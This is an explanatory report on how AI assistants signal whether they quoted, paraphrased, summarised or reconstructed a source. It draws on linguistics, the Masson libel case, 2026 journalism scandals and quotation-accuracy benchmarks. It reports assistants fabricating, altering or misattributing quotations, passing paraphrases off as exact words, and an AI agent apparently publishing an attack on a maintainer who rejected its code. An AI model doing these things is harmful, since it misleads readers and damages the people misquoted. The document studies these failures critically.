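# How an AI assistant should signal how faithfully it reproduced a source

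## What are the kinds of reproduction, and what does each promise the reader?

People often ask AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to pass on what somebody else wrote or said, such as the notice period in a lease, the result of a drug trial or a minister's statement. An assistant can do this in five ways, each of which commits it to something different.

A verbatim quotation gives the source's exact words in their original order, and the writer promises that the wording is the source's own. A paraphrase restates a particular passage in other words at about the same level of detail, and the writer promises that the passage's meaning is unchanged. A summary is shorter than its source and leaves things out on purpose, so the writer is also responsible for choosing what to omit. A translation puts the source's words into another language, and the writer promises that the meaning is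 preserved. A reconstruction is a best guess at what a source says, made without the full text at hand, and the writer promises little more than having some reason for the guess.

Readers tell these kinds of reproduction apart by what can be called fidelity marks: quotation marks, a phrase such as "in other words" or "from memory", a label, or a link to the passage. A citation alone does not distinguish them. *What are Quotations?*, a writing centre handout from Southern Utah University, has students cite both exact words and paraphrases, so only the quotation marks separate the two. For long quotations, the handout uses indentation instead of quotation marks.

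### One sentence in five versions

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She added long notes of her own, and people have repeated one sentence from the last note ever since.

A direct quotation of the sentence reads, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything." Changing, dropping or adding a single word would make this false as a quotation, even if the change were harmless.

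A paraphrase should preserve the source's meaning, but the writer can choose the wording. One example is "Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine makes no claim at all to be the source of anything new." "Lovelace wrote that no machine could ever originate anything" would be false, because she was writing about one engine.

A ten-word sentence leaves little to summarise, so a summary has to cover the paragraph around it: Lovelace denied that the Engine could originate anything and said its job was to carry out what people already know how to order, but she expected it to help science indirectly. Without the last clause, every remaining statement would still be correct, but the summary would be unfair, because Lovelace went on to argue that putting mathematics into a form the machine could use would help people understand the mathematics in new ways.

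Lovelace's sentence about the Analytical Engine can be translated into French as *La machine analytique ne prétend nullement être à l'origine de quoi que ce soit.* The word "originate" is easy to mistranslate. A translator who chose *produire* (to produce) would have Lovelace denying that the Engine produces anything, although she explains in the same note how it could compute the Bernoulli numbers.

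A reconstruction gives what the writer remembers of a source, as in "From memory, Lovelace said something like: the machine can't create anything, it just does what we tell it." Its details can be wrong without breaking its promise to the reader. It becomes false if the writer drops "from memory" and puts quotation marks around the rest, or if the writer remembers nothing and makes up something that sounds like her. A reconstruction that happens to match the source word for word is still a reconstruction, because the term describes how the writer arrived at the words.

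In his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing put Lovelace's sentence in quotation marks but left out the word "whatever". The omission loses only a little emphasis, but it makes the quotation wrong as a record of her words. A few pages later, he restated her objection without quotation marks, as the claim that the machine can only do what we tell it to do. This restatement changes much more. Its "only" comes from combining two of her sentences, and it drops her condition that we must *know how* to give the order. One can argue about whether it is a fair paraphrase, but it isn't a misquotation, because Turing didn't present it as her exact words.

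### Direct and indirect speech

Philosophers and linguists explain the difference through direct and indirect speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates both with a remark by the philosopher W. V. Quine. The direct report is *Quine said, "Quotation has a certain anomalous feature."* The indirect report is *Quine said that quotation has a certain anomalous feature.* The direct report is about the words Quine used, and the indirect report is about what he claimed.

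That is why synonyms cannot change places inside quotation marks. "Bachelor" has eight letters; "unmarried man" does not, although the two mean the same. Turing's slip shows the effect on a report:

- Lovelace wrote, "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions to originate anything."
- Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine has no pretensions to originate anything.

After "wrote", the two lines differ only in punctuation and the word "that". The lower line is true, but the upper one is false because she didn't write those exact words.

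Even in indirect speech, however, a reporter cannot freely swap terms. The earth is the third planet from the sun, but "Galileo said that the earth moves" does not seem to imply that Galileo said that the third planet from the sun moves. Donald Davidson proposed that the reporter in effect says "Galileo said that" and then utters "the earth moves", which matches Galileo's own utterance in content. Lepore (1998), in *Indirect quotation*, notes that the proposal never won general acceptance because some critics find it too strong and others too weak. Philosophers therefore have no agreed test for when two sentences say the same thing, so a paraphrase makes a less precise promise than a quotation does.

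A sentence can also mix direct and indirect quotation, as newspaper reports often do. In *Quine said that quotation "has a certain anomalous feature"*, the writer promises the exact words inside the quotation marks but only the meaning of the rest.

Linguists who study style have drawn a finer scale. McIntyre and Walker, in *Annotating a corpus of Early Modern English writing for categories of discourse presentation*, give six reports of one utterance, "I love corpus linguistics!", following a model that Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short proposed in 1981. The first report gives only the exact words, and the second adds "he said". The other four are, in order, "He said that he loved corpus linguistics", "He loved corpus linguistics!", "He expressed his enjoyment" and "He spoke loudly". The claim to faithfulness weakens until the last report conveys only that someone spoke loudly. The fourth, which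 linguists call free indirect speech, keeps some of the speaker's flavour but has no reporting clause, and McIntyre and Walker point out that only the context shows it is a report. An assistant that reads Lovelace's note and then writes "The Engine originates nothing!" likewise leaves its reader unsure whether the claim is Lovelace's or its own.

Researchers took longer to place summaries on such a scale. Short (2012), in *Discourse presentation and speech (and writing, but not thought) summary*, treats the summary of speech and writing as a distinct phenomenon that earlier work had neglected, and argues that studying it helps preserve the idea of degrees of faithfulness.

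Some researchers have rejected that idea and proposed abandoning faithfulness altogether, even for direct speech. They have a point, since a friend who says "and she was like, 'no way am I paying that'" is not offering a transcript. *Revisiting the notion of faithfulness in discourse presentation using a corpus approach* (Short, Semino and Wynne, 2002) answers them by keeping the notion but making it depend on context. That seems right, and courts reason in much the same way. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that quotation marks in general indicate that a passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim, but it listed exceptions, including a work whose author acknowledges recreating conversations from memory. An assistant's answer usually contains no such acknowledgement and reads like reference prose, so readers have good reason to assume that its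 quotation marks enclose the exact words.

The same judgment shows that a misquotation can be false without doing harm. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over quotations that did not match her tapes. The Court granted that any alteration of a verbatim quotation is in some sense false. In libel, though, it counted a deliberate alteration as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changed the meaning. Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, objected that a reporter who knowingly attributes to someone words they did not say has already met that standard. The majority was deciding when a speaker can recover damages for an injured reputation, which is a narrower question than whether the reader got the speaker's exact words, as quotation marks imply.

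### Exact, faithful and true

The rest of this report distinguishes three terms. A passage is *exact* if it has the same words as the source. A reproduction of any of the five kinds is *faithful* if it conveys the source's meaning without additions or distortion. A statement is *true* if it matches the facts, which a source can get wrong.

A quotation can use a speaker's exact words and still misrepresent him. In one of Malcolm's disputed passages, Masson describes how Kurt Eissler, a senior analyst, pressed him to keep quiet about his dismissal from the Freud Archives. In the article, Eissler says that silence is the honourable thing, and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". The words were largely Masson's own, but Malcolm had cut the part of the tape where Eissler also tells Masson that he would save face and might get his job back. The cut made Masson seem to reject an appeal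 to honour, when he had partly been rejecting a bribe. The Supreme Court thought the difference material, and remarked that a quotation with every word intact can mislead when taken out of context.

A faithful reproduction can also be wrong. The French edition of Menabrea's article contained a printer's error in a phrase that should have read "in the case of n = 1/0". Lovelace translated the error literally, and some later readers took the resulting mathematical mistake as evidence against her competence. A 1953 reprint corrected it without comment, which made the text more accurate but a worse record of what Lovelace had published. An assistant that silently corrects a mistake in a document does the same, and its user may have wanted to know about the mistake.

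### How a language model makes a copy

When someone copies a paragraph in a word processor, the software transfers the characters and they arrive unchanged. A language model transfers nothing. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, given all the text so far; the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. For a context *x*, the probability of an output *y*₁ … *y*ₙ is therefore a product:

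P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model produces quotations, paraphrases and inventions by this same procedure. It copies a passage when each token it chooses matches the next token of the source. If a model got each token right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 200-token passage intact about 82 per cent of the time. The quotation marks are tokens too, and the model produces the opening one before any of the words it is meant to mark as exact.

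Language models learn components for copying text, including *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second set of heads that carry over the meaning of whole words and work alongside the first. When the researchers disabled the 32 strongest token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B, a small open model, and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead. "My comments to his lines" became "my comments on his lines", and the phrase "not without pleasure" disappeared. After the same intervention, Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in computer code as an equivalent one-line expression. These experiments deliberately disabled parts of small models, so they do not establish that ordinary misquotations in large assistants arise this way. But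 they illustrate how a passage could shift from copying to paraphrase without any visible sign.

Large models still have this difficulty. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings to reproduce exactly, and all of them failed on a substantial share. They suggest that models look for a stretch of similar text and continue from there instead of keeping track of their position, so repeated substrings cause errors. They deliberately chose repetitive strings (long runs of zeros and ones, readings from a periodic wave), and ordinary prose is much less repetitive. But *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) also found that standard generation often fails to reproduce a long passage from the input, and concluded that exact copying does not simply follow from learning to predict the next token.

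Could the model at least record when it is copying? Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built models with something close to such a record. Beside the usual component that scores the vocabulary, theirs have another that points back at positions in the context. The final probability of a token *v* blends the two:

p(v) = (1 − λ) · p_vocabulary(v) + λ · p_copy(v)

The weight λ, which the model recomputes at each step, measures how much it relies on copying. Readers don't see λ, and a word looks the same whether λ was near one or near zero. An operator could log the value, but it would be a poor guide to quotation, because a model can reuse a word without quoting. Godey and Artzi note that about 60 per cent of the tokens in a popular training corpus have appeared earlier in the same context.

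### Provided and recalled sources

All of these experiments concern a *provided source*, a text that is in the assistant's context because the user uploaded it or a tool fetched it. The model's copying mechanisms can therefore access the exact words, and ordinary software can run a *string match*, a check that the quoted passage occurs in the source text.

Such a check compares a quotation only with the copy provided, which may contain errors. One machine-read scan of Turing's article garbles the word "know" in his quotation from Lovelace into a string that is not English. An assistant that corrected the word would quote Turing accurately but fail the string match, which it would pass by copying the error. The assistant may also receive only part of a text, such as a search excerpt or the first pages of a long file. It can quote that part, but anything it offers about the rest is reconstruction.

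A *recalled source* is a text the assistant knows only from training. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights but does not store the documents for later lookup, so the assistant has no copy to check its wording against when it answers. It may still reproduce a famous sentence perfectly, and very likely would reproduce Lovelace's. But it generates an obscure sentence by the same process and can present it just as fluently in quotation marks, so both are reconstructions unless someone retrieves the text and compares.

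## What happens when a paraphrase is taken for a quotation?

In 2026, a technology reporter, a former newspaper editor and a writer whose book was about truth each published quotations attributed to people who had never said them. All three had used AI tools. The reporter and the editor said that paraphrases had ended up inside quotation marks, and the book writer said that AI had altered some quotations during editing. Together, their accounts show several points at which a writer can lose track of whose words a sentence contains.

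### A paraphrase in a reporter's notes

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a software library, wrote on his blog about an AI agent that had apparently published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted him as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Those words do not appear in the blog, as 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

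Benj Edwards, one of the article's two reporters, took full responsibility in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* printed in full. He was ill with Covid and working from bed. To collect quotations for his outline, he tried an experimental tool that was supposed to extract verbatim passages from the blog post. The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. That exchange left him with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words", which went into his notes as quotations. He didn't compare the notes with the blog post before drafting.

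On this account, the information was lost when the text moved from the ChatGPT window to the notes. Edwards had set out to collect exact words, and he treated the text as exact even though it came from a different tool, which he had asked for something else. He did not say in his statement whether ChatGPT had put quotation marks around the text. Searching the post for the quoted words would have exposed the error in seconds, since the post was only a couple of pages long.

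Others described the error more harshly. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations "fabricated". Shambaugh, quoted by Techdirt, said they "never existed" and appeared to be AI hallucinations. These descriptions partly agree with Edwards's, because ChatGPT could have reworded ideas from the post. But Edwards did not identify a passage that the false quotation paraphrases. Ars Technica retracted the article and later dismissed him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

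### Quotations written from summaries

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, became a "Journalism and Society" fellow at the publisher Mediahuis in October 2025. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reported that the following March, NRC found false quotations in 15 of the 53 pieces he had written since then. Euronews (2026) reported that there were "dozens" of false quotations and that seven of the people quoted had confirmed they never made the statements. NRC's reporters could not find some of the quotations in the articles and studies he cited as their sources. Mediahuis suspended him. Two of its newspapers had reprinted some of the pieces and took them down, according to The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026).

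Vandermeersch explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and written from them. He conceded that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the statements as paraphrases, and that some reflected his own interpretation. By relying on the summaries, he lost the reports' exact wording. He would have had to check any passages in quotation marks against the reports.

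In the Columbia Journalism Review article *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted rejected this explanation. He had attributed invented quotations to eight people in a post about the magazine's issue on the future of journalism. The article's author looked for their own supposed remark about "immersive knowledge", found no sign of having made it, and replied, "These words could not have been paraphrased because they did not exist".

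The objection is correct. Even without quotation marks, "She said that the rent was too high" is false if she never said anything of the kind. Removing the marks would have fixed Vandermeersch's sentences only where the source expressed the same idea.

### Quotations changed during editing

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Within days, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporter had reviewed. In October, Rosenbaum's *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026) put the number that failed checking at 26. The book has more than 400 citations, and five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes, had missed these errors.

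The people the newspaper contacted described quite different faults:

- Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, denied ever saying the passage attributed to her, which compares a language model to a mirror.
- Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that two quotations attributed to her book were not in it and were also wrong. She would never claim, for example, that emotions are reactions to the truth.
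- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- Lee McIntyre, a philosopher, recognised the first part of his quotation but not the second. He thought the second part would probably be acceptable as a description of his work "without the quotation marks".

McIntyre's case is the clearest example of a paraphrase presented as a quotation. Broussard's quotation was exact, and only the citation was wrong. Barrett's quotation would have been false even as a paraphrase.

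Rosenbaum says that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing, which is easy to believe of a tool asked to refine prose. A writer can therefore check a quotation, find it correct and still publish a false one after later polishing. But this can explain only quotations that were once correct. In Barrett's case, the tool would have had to replace her view with one she rejects, so it seems more likely that AI invented her quotations during the research.

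Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgements that he used AI. The disclosure could not tell readers which of the book's quotations to doubt.

### What the cases establish

In a fourth case, the AI tool supplied the quotation marks. On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had switched parties turncoats. The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper explained that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views "that A.I. rendered as a quotation". Even if the reporter copied the tool's output exactly, the article would still have misquoted him.

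These cases show that the error can arise in the tool, the notes, the drafting and probably the editing, but not how often it happens. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, keeps a list of such incidents for the trade magazine Press Gazette, but nobody knows how many articles reporters wrote with AI help and got right. The known cases are also skewed, because they usually come to light when a reader or the person quoted notices something odd, and a false quotation that its supposed speaker would agree with may never draw a complaint.

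The explanations come from writers who were defending their reputations, and mistaking a paraphrase for a quotation is less embarrassing to admit than publishing an invented quotation. In every case, someone also published the words without checking them against the source. Better labels from the assistant would have helped only if the writer had noticed them and copied them into the draft.

### What the law expects of a quotation

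Vandermeersch's defence that some quotations reflected his interpretation resembles one that American courts considered in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*. A federal appeals court had protected altered quotations if they were a "rational interpretation" of what Jeffrey Masson told Janet Malcolm. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test. It reasoned that a writer needs some freedom to interpret an ambiguous source, but that quotation marks indicate to the reader that the writer is *not* interpreting. American law would not necessarily govern Vandermeersch's newsletter.

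The Court also rejected Masson's proposal that writers could knowingly change only grammar and syntax. Interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and the justices saw no way to separate tidying from other changes except by what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. They therefore compared the tapes with the printed passages. Masson said on tape that he "just liked" the name Moussaieff, and the Court found no material difference between this and the printed version, "it sounded better". He also said on tape that two senior analysts saw him as "a private asset but a public liability", which Malcolm printed as a remark that he was "like an intellectual gigolo". The Court thought a jury could find this passage, and four of the other five, materially different from what he said.

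A false quotation can harm someone in two ways, according to the judgment. It can attribute a false statement of fact to them, such as an official's admission of a crime. It can also make them look arrogant or foolish, whether or not the quoted claim is true. The Court's example was John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus, which could have harmed him if a reporter had invented it. The justices added that people readily believe words that discredit the speaker, so an unflattering paraphrase can do more damage when it appears in quotation marks.

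Even so, a public figure has to prove that the writer knew the quotation was false or had serious doubts about it and published anyway, not just that the writer was careless. Masson eventually lost because a second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel requires, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*. A reporter who trusts an AI tool's output may well escape liability for the same reason. And if the false words don't harm a reputation, as in McIntyre's case, there is no libel.

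### False quotations in court filings

Lawyers face a stricter rule when they quote judicial decisions to a court, because a false quotation can be penalised even if it injures no one's reputation. In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, in May 2026, a federal court in Alabama disqualified a lawyer from the case after they had used ChatGPT and submitted four false quotations from case law. The court also barred the lawyer from practising before it for six months and referred them to the bar. On the same day, it only admonished a person without a lawyer who had submitted two false quotations.

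Both decisions appear in Damien Charlotin's public database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026. Of the 50 most recent, which span eleven days, 14 involved false quotations, and four of those had no other kind of error recorded. Invented material, mostly case law, appeared in 42 of the 50. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025, also puts invented citations first and lists false quotations among the other frequent types.

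The total has kept growing. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also describes a Texas proposal that would make anyone who signs a filing vouch that its quotations are not fabricated. These figures are not error rates, because nobody counts the filings with correct quotations and courts miss some false quotations.

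A false quotation is harder to notice when it is attributed to a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, describe a plaintiff who attributed a sentence about the courts' "inherent power to police themselves" to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO*. The decision does not contain that sentence, but checking only the case name would not have exposed the error. To test automated checkers, the researchers changed one or two words in genuine quotations, so that "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". GPT-5, equipped with legal search tools, caught 95.2 per cent of these changes. But across all kinds of error, only 40.8 per cent of the passages it flagged contained one.

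### How readers respond

The Supreme Court reasoned that quotation marks add authority to a statement, a judgment about how a reasonable reader would understand them. A search found no experiment that varied only the quotation marks in an AI answer, and the closest experiments concern citations. Quotations are rare even in the systems researchers build. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of how language models present evidence, identifies six styles, and direct quotation appears in only one of the tasks it covers.

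Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to participants from a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Some saw answers with reference links and others saw them without. The links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. Both effects were the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

A smaller experiment found that the quality of citations mattered somewhat. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with links taken from other people's questions. They estimated that having citations raised trust by about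 0.39 points and that using random ones reduced this gain by about 0.27, so irrelevant links still earned slightly more trust than none. But their model overstates its precision because it treats some 3,000 ratings from 303 people as independent, and Li and Aral's much larger sample is the better guide.

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10 per cent. "Checking" meant only holding the mouse over a number to see a web address. When participants checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Anyone who wanted to verify a quotation would also have to open the page and find the words.

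Li and Aral also tested colour highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The highlighting made people less willing to trust and share the answer, whether the confidence shown was high or low. An honest "from memory" label may have a similar effect, although neither experiment tested one.

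## How exactly do assistants quote text they have in front of them?

Readers who seldom open a source rely on the assistant to copy it correctly. Assistants were quoting public broadcasters' articles, so the broadcasters were among the first to measure how often the quotes were accurate.

### The broadcasters' audits of 2025

In December 2024 the BBC opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asked them questions about the news and had its journalists review the answers. Owen (2025) reported for Nieman Lab that 13 per cent of the quotations sourced from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article cited. The sample was small. Kowatek's *Over half of LLM-written news summaries have “significant issues”*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, gives the count as eight of 62 quotations, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 23 per cent.

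The BBC then repeated the exercise with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. In response to a shared set of questions, the assistants gave 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, and the EBU found significant problems with the accuracy of the quotations in 12 per cent of those answers. The rate was highest for Gemini, at 20 per cent of 290 answers, and lowest for Copilot, which quoted least, at 4 per cent of 190. That leaves a combined rate of roughly 10 per cent for ChatGPT and Perplexity.

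The two headline figures are similar but measure different things. The BBC counted quotations, while the EBU counted answers, however many quotations each contained. The EBU also called a problem significant only if it could materially mislead the user, so its 12 per cent excludes harmless rewording. The share of answers with any inexact quotation was presumably higher.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sets out the standard behind these judgments. A quotation should contain the exact words a person said, in the same order, name the right speaker and be recognisable as a quotation. Assistants broke this standard in four ways:

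- They fabricated quotations. Gemini wrote that Viktor Orbán "is described as" Putin's "bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that does not occur in the source it gave.
- They altered quotations. Perplexity had Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, say that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". She had said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".
- They named the wrong speaker. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the source it cited correctly gave those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.
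- They left out the marks. In an answer about why Zelensky does not wear suits, Perplexity used no quotation marks to separate quotations from paraphrases, according to the evaluator from the American broadcaster NPR.

Perplexity's version of Graham's remark is a fair paraphrase, but it appeared under the heading "Key Quotes".

A misplaced quotation mark can also alter a quotation. Asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had described the American measures as a "stupid trade war". Trudeau's words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." Radio-Canada's evaluator noted that several news outlets had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war, and thought the mistake probably came from there. Such a report is accurate because it puts only "stupid" in quotation marks. By including "trade war" in the quotation,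 ChatGPT attributed the reporters' words to Trudeau.

These results come from the models of 2025. The free version of ChatGPT that the EBU tested ran on GPT-4o, and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. The auditors saw only the finished answers, so they could not tell whether an assistant had read the whole article, a search excerpt or nothing. Some of the false quotations may therefore have come from memory, which is a separate problem. To measure copying alone, a researcher has to put the text into the model's context and compare the output with the original.

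### From a claim to a quotation that supports it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this with fourteen models and four American medical guidelines, which covered heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They had a language model write 222 questions, three for each of 74 guideline sections. Another model selected the relevant sections once, and all fourteen models received the same ones. The models were instructed to answer in two or three short sentences and to follow every clinical claim with a citation containing "a SHORT verbatim passage copied from the section text".

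The evaluation then put every answer through four stages:

1. Software removed the quotations and split the remaining prose into sentences, and a language model kept the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether a citation followed each claim.
3. A string match checked whether the quotation occurred in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses.
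4. A language model acting as judge saw only the question, the claim and its matching quotations, and decided whether they supported every point of the claim.

The columns below show the share of each model's claims that passed each stage. The last column also includes claims that a second search of the guidelines could support.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Quotation gives full support | Supported after second search |
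|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
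| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact quotation to more than 90 per cent of their claims, with no help beyond the instruction. The other three, all small models, failed in different ways. Only 69.0 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the source, and fewer than half matched it character for character. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where Zhang and colleagues counted them only towards the last claim. When they let a citation cover up to five preceding claims, the model's coverage rose from 49.6 to 86.3 per cent, although a reader would then have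 to work out which quotation belonged to which sentence.

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the string match, 99.5 per cent of them character for character. The missing 2 per cent in its row are claims without a citation. But its quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of its claims. The judge found partial support for nearly all the rest and no support for two.

When a sentence was wrong, it was usually because it contained a detail that the quotation did not. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The passage it quoted gives the dose and the purpose but does not mention the twelfth week. Less often, the model strengthened a recommendation or applied it to more patients than the quoted passage covered.

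Length explains some of the difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, whose quotations fully supported about 38 and 75.6 per cent of their quoted claims respectively. Just over half of Opus 5's quoted claims ran to 35 words or more, compared with 29 per cent of GPT-5.4's, and a long sentence has more points to support. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length. Its quotations fully supported 81.0 per cent of its claims under 25 words and 72.1 per cent of the longest ones, compared with 59.3 and 28.1 per cent for Opus 5. If Opus 5 had written GPT-5.4's mix of short and long sentences and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate for quoted claims would have risen only to about 45 per cent.

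Opus 5 quoted slightly more than GPT-5.4, at about 285 characters per claim compared with about 260. The remaining difference seems to come from drafting. GPT-5.4 kept its sentences closer to the passages it copied, while Opus 5 combined details from several places and quoted only some of them.

The second search supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues took the claims with an unsupported detail, showed each to a language model along with the guideline sections that the answering model had read, and asked for a passage stating the missing part. Software then checked that the passage was in the text. The search succeeded for 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims, which raises its total from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. A model can, for example, read the week in which to start aspirin in one sentence and report it beside a quotation of another. The 85.1 per cent may be somewhat too high, because nobody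 separately judged whether the new passages supported the claims.

The instruction to keep quotations short also contributed. When the researchers asked instead for a passage "that supports EVERY point the claim makes", the average quotation grew by 27 per cent. Full support rose to 54.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 88.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, and the string-match results hardly changed. A developer can therefore fix part of the problem by changing a few words of the prompt.

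The exact percentages depend on the run and the judge. In two further runs, Opus 5 scored 43.4 and 43.2 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3 and 78.5. Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, gave both models lower scores, but the gap between them stayed about the same. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the main judge on about nine in ten. The test was easy in one important respect, because the questions came from the guidelines and the answer was always there to quote. A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still be medically correct, but a clinician who sees an accurate quotation beside it may assume that the quotation supports the whole claim.

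### Why other studies found less exact copying

Two other studies from 2026 got much lower figures for some large models, although GPT-5.4 is the only model that all three studies tested. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 67 questions based on queries to a veterinary information service, with up to ten journal articles for each question. The models had to support every factual statement with an excerpt, and they produced 12,653 excerpts in total. The share of excerpts that appeared word for word on the cited lines was 93.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 88.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 84.4 for Qwen 3.5, 80.2 for GPT-5.4, 71.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 41.5 for Mistral Small 4.

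Many of the failures were not misquotations. GPT-5.4 often shortened its excerpts with ellipses, and counting these as correct, along with excerpts from elsewhere in the same article, raises its score to 95.2 per cent. Kartáč and colleagues used a language model to sort the remaining failures into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications, and its labels matched theirs on 89 per cent of a sample. By this count, about 3 per cent of the excerpts from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were paraphrases presented as the source's words, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23 per cent for Mistral Small 4. Mistral Small 4 also fabricated all or part of another 14 per cent.

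The lowest figures for large models come from Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*. They were building a system that turns interviews with parents into education plans for children with special needs. Each plan lists the parents' concerns, with a quotation for each. On ten test interviews in Chinese, DeepSeek V3.2 copied 38 of 40 quotations exactly and Llama 4 Maverick copied 34 of 36, but GPT-5.4 copied only 15 of 32 and Gemini 3 Flash only 13 of 32.

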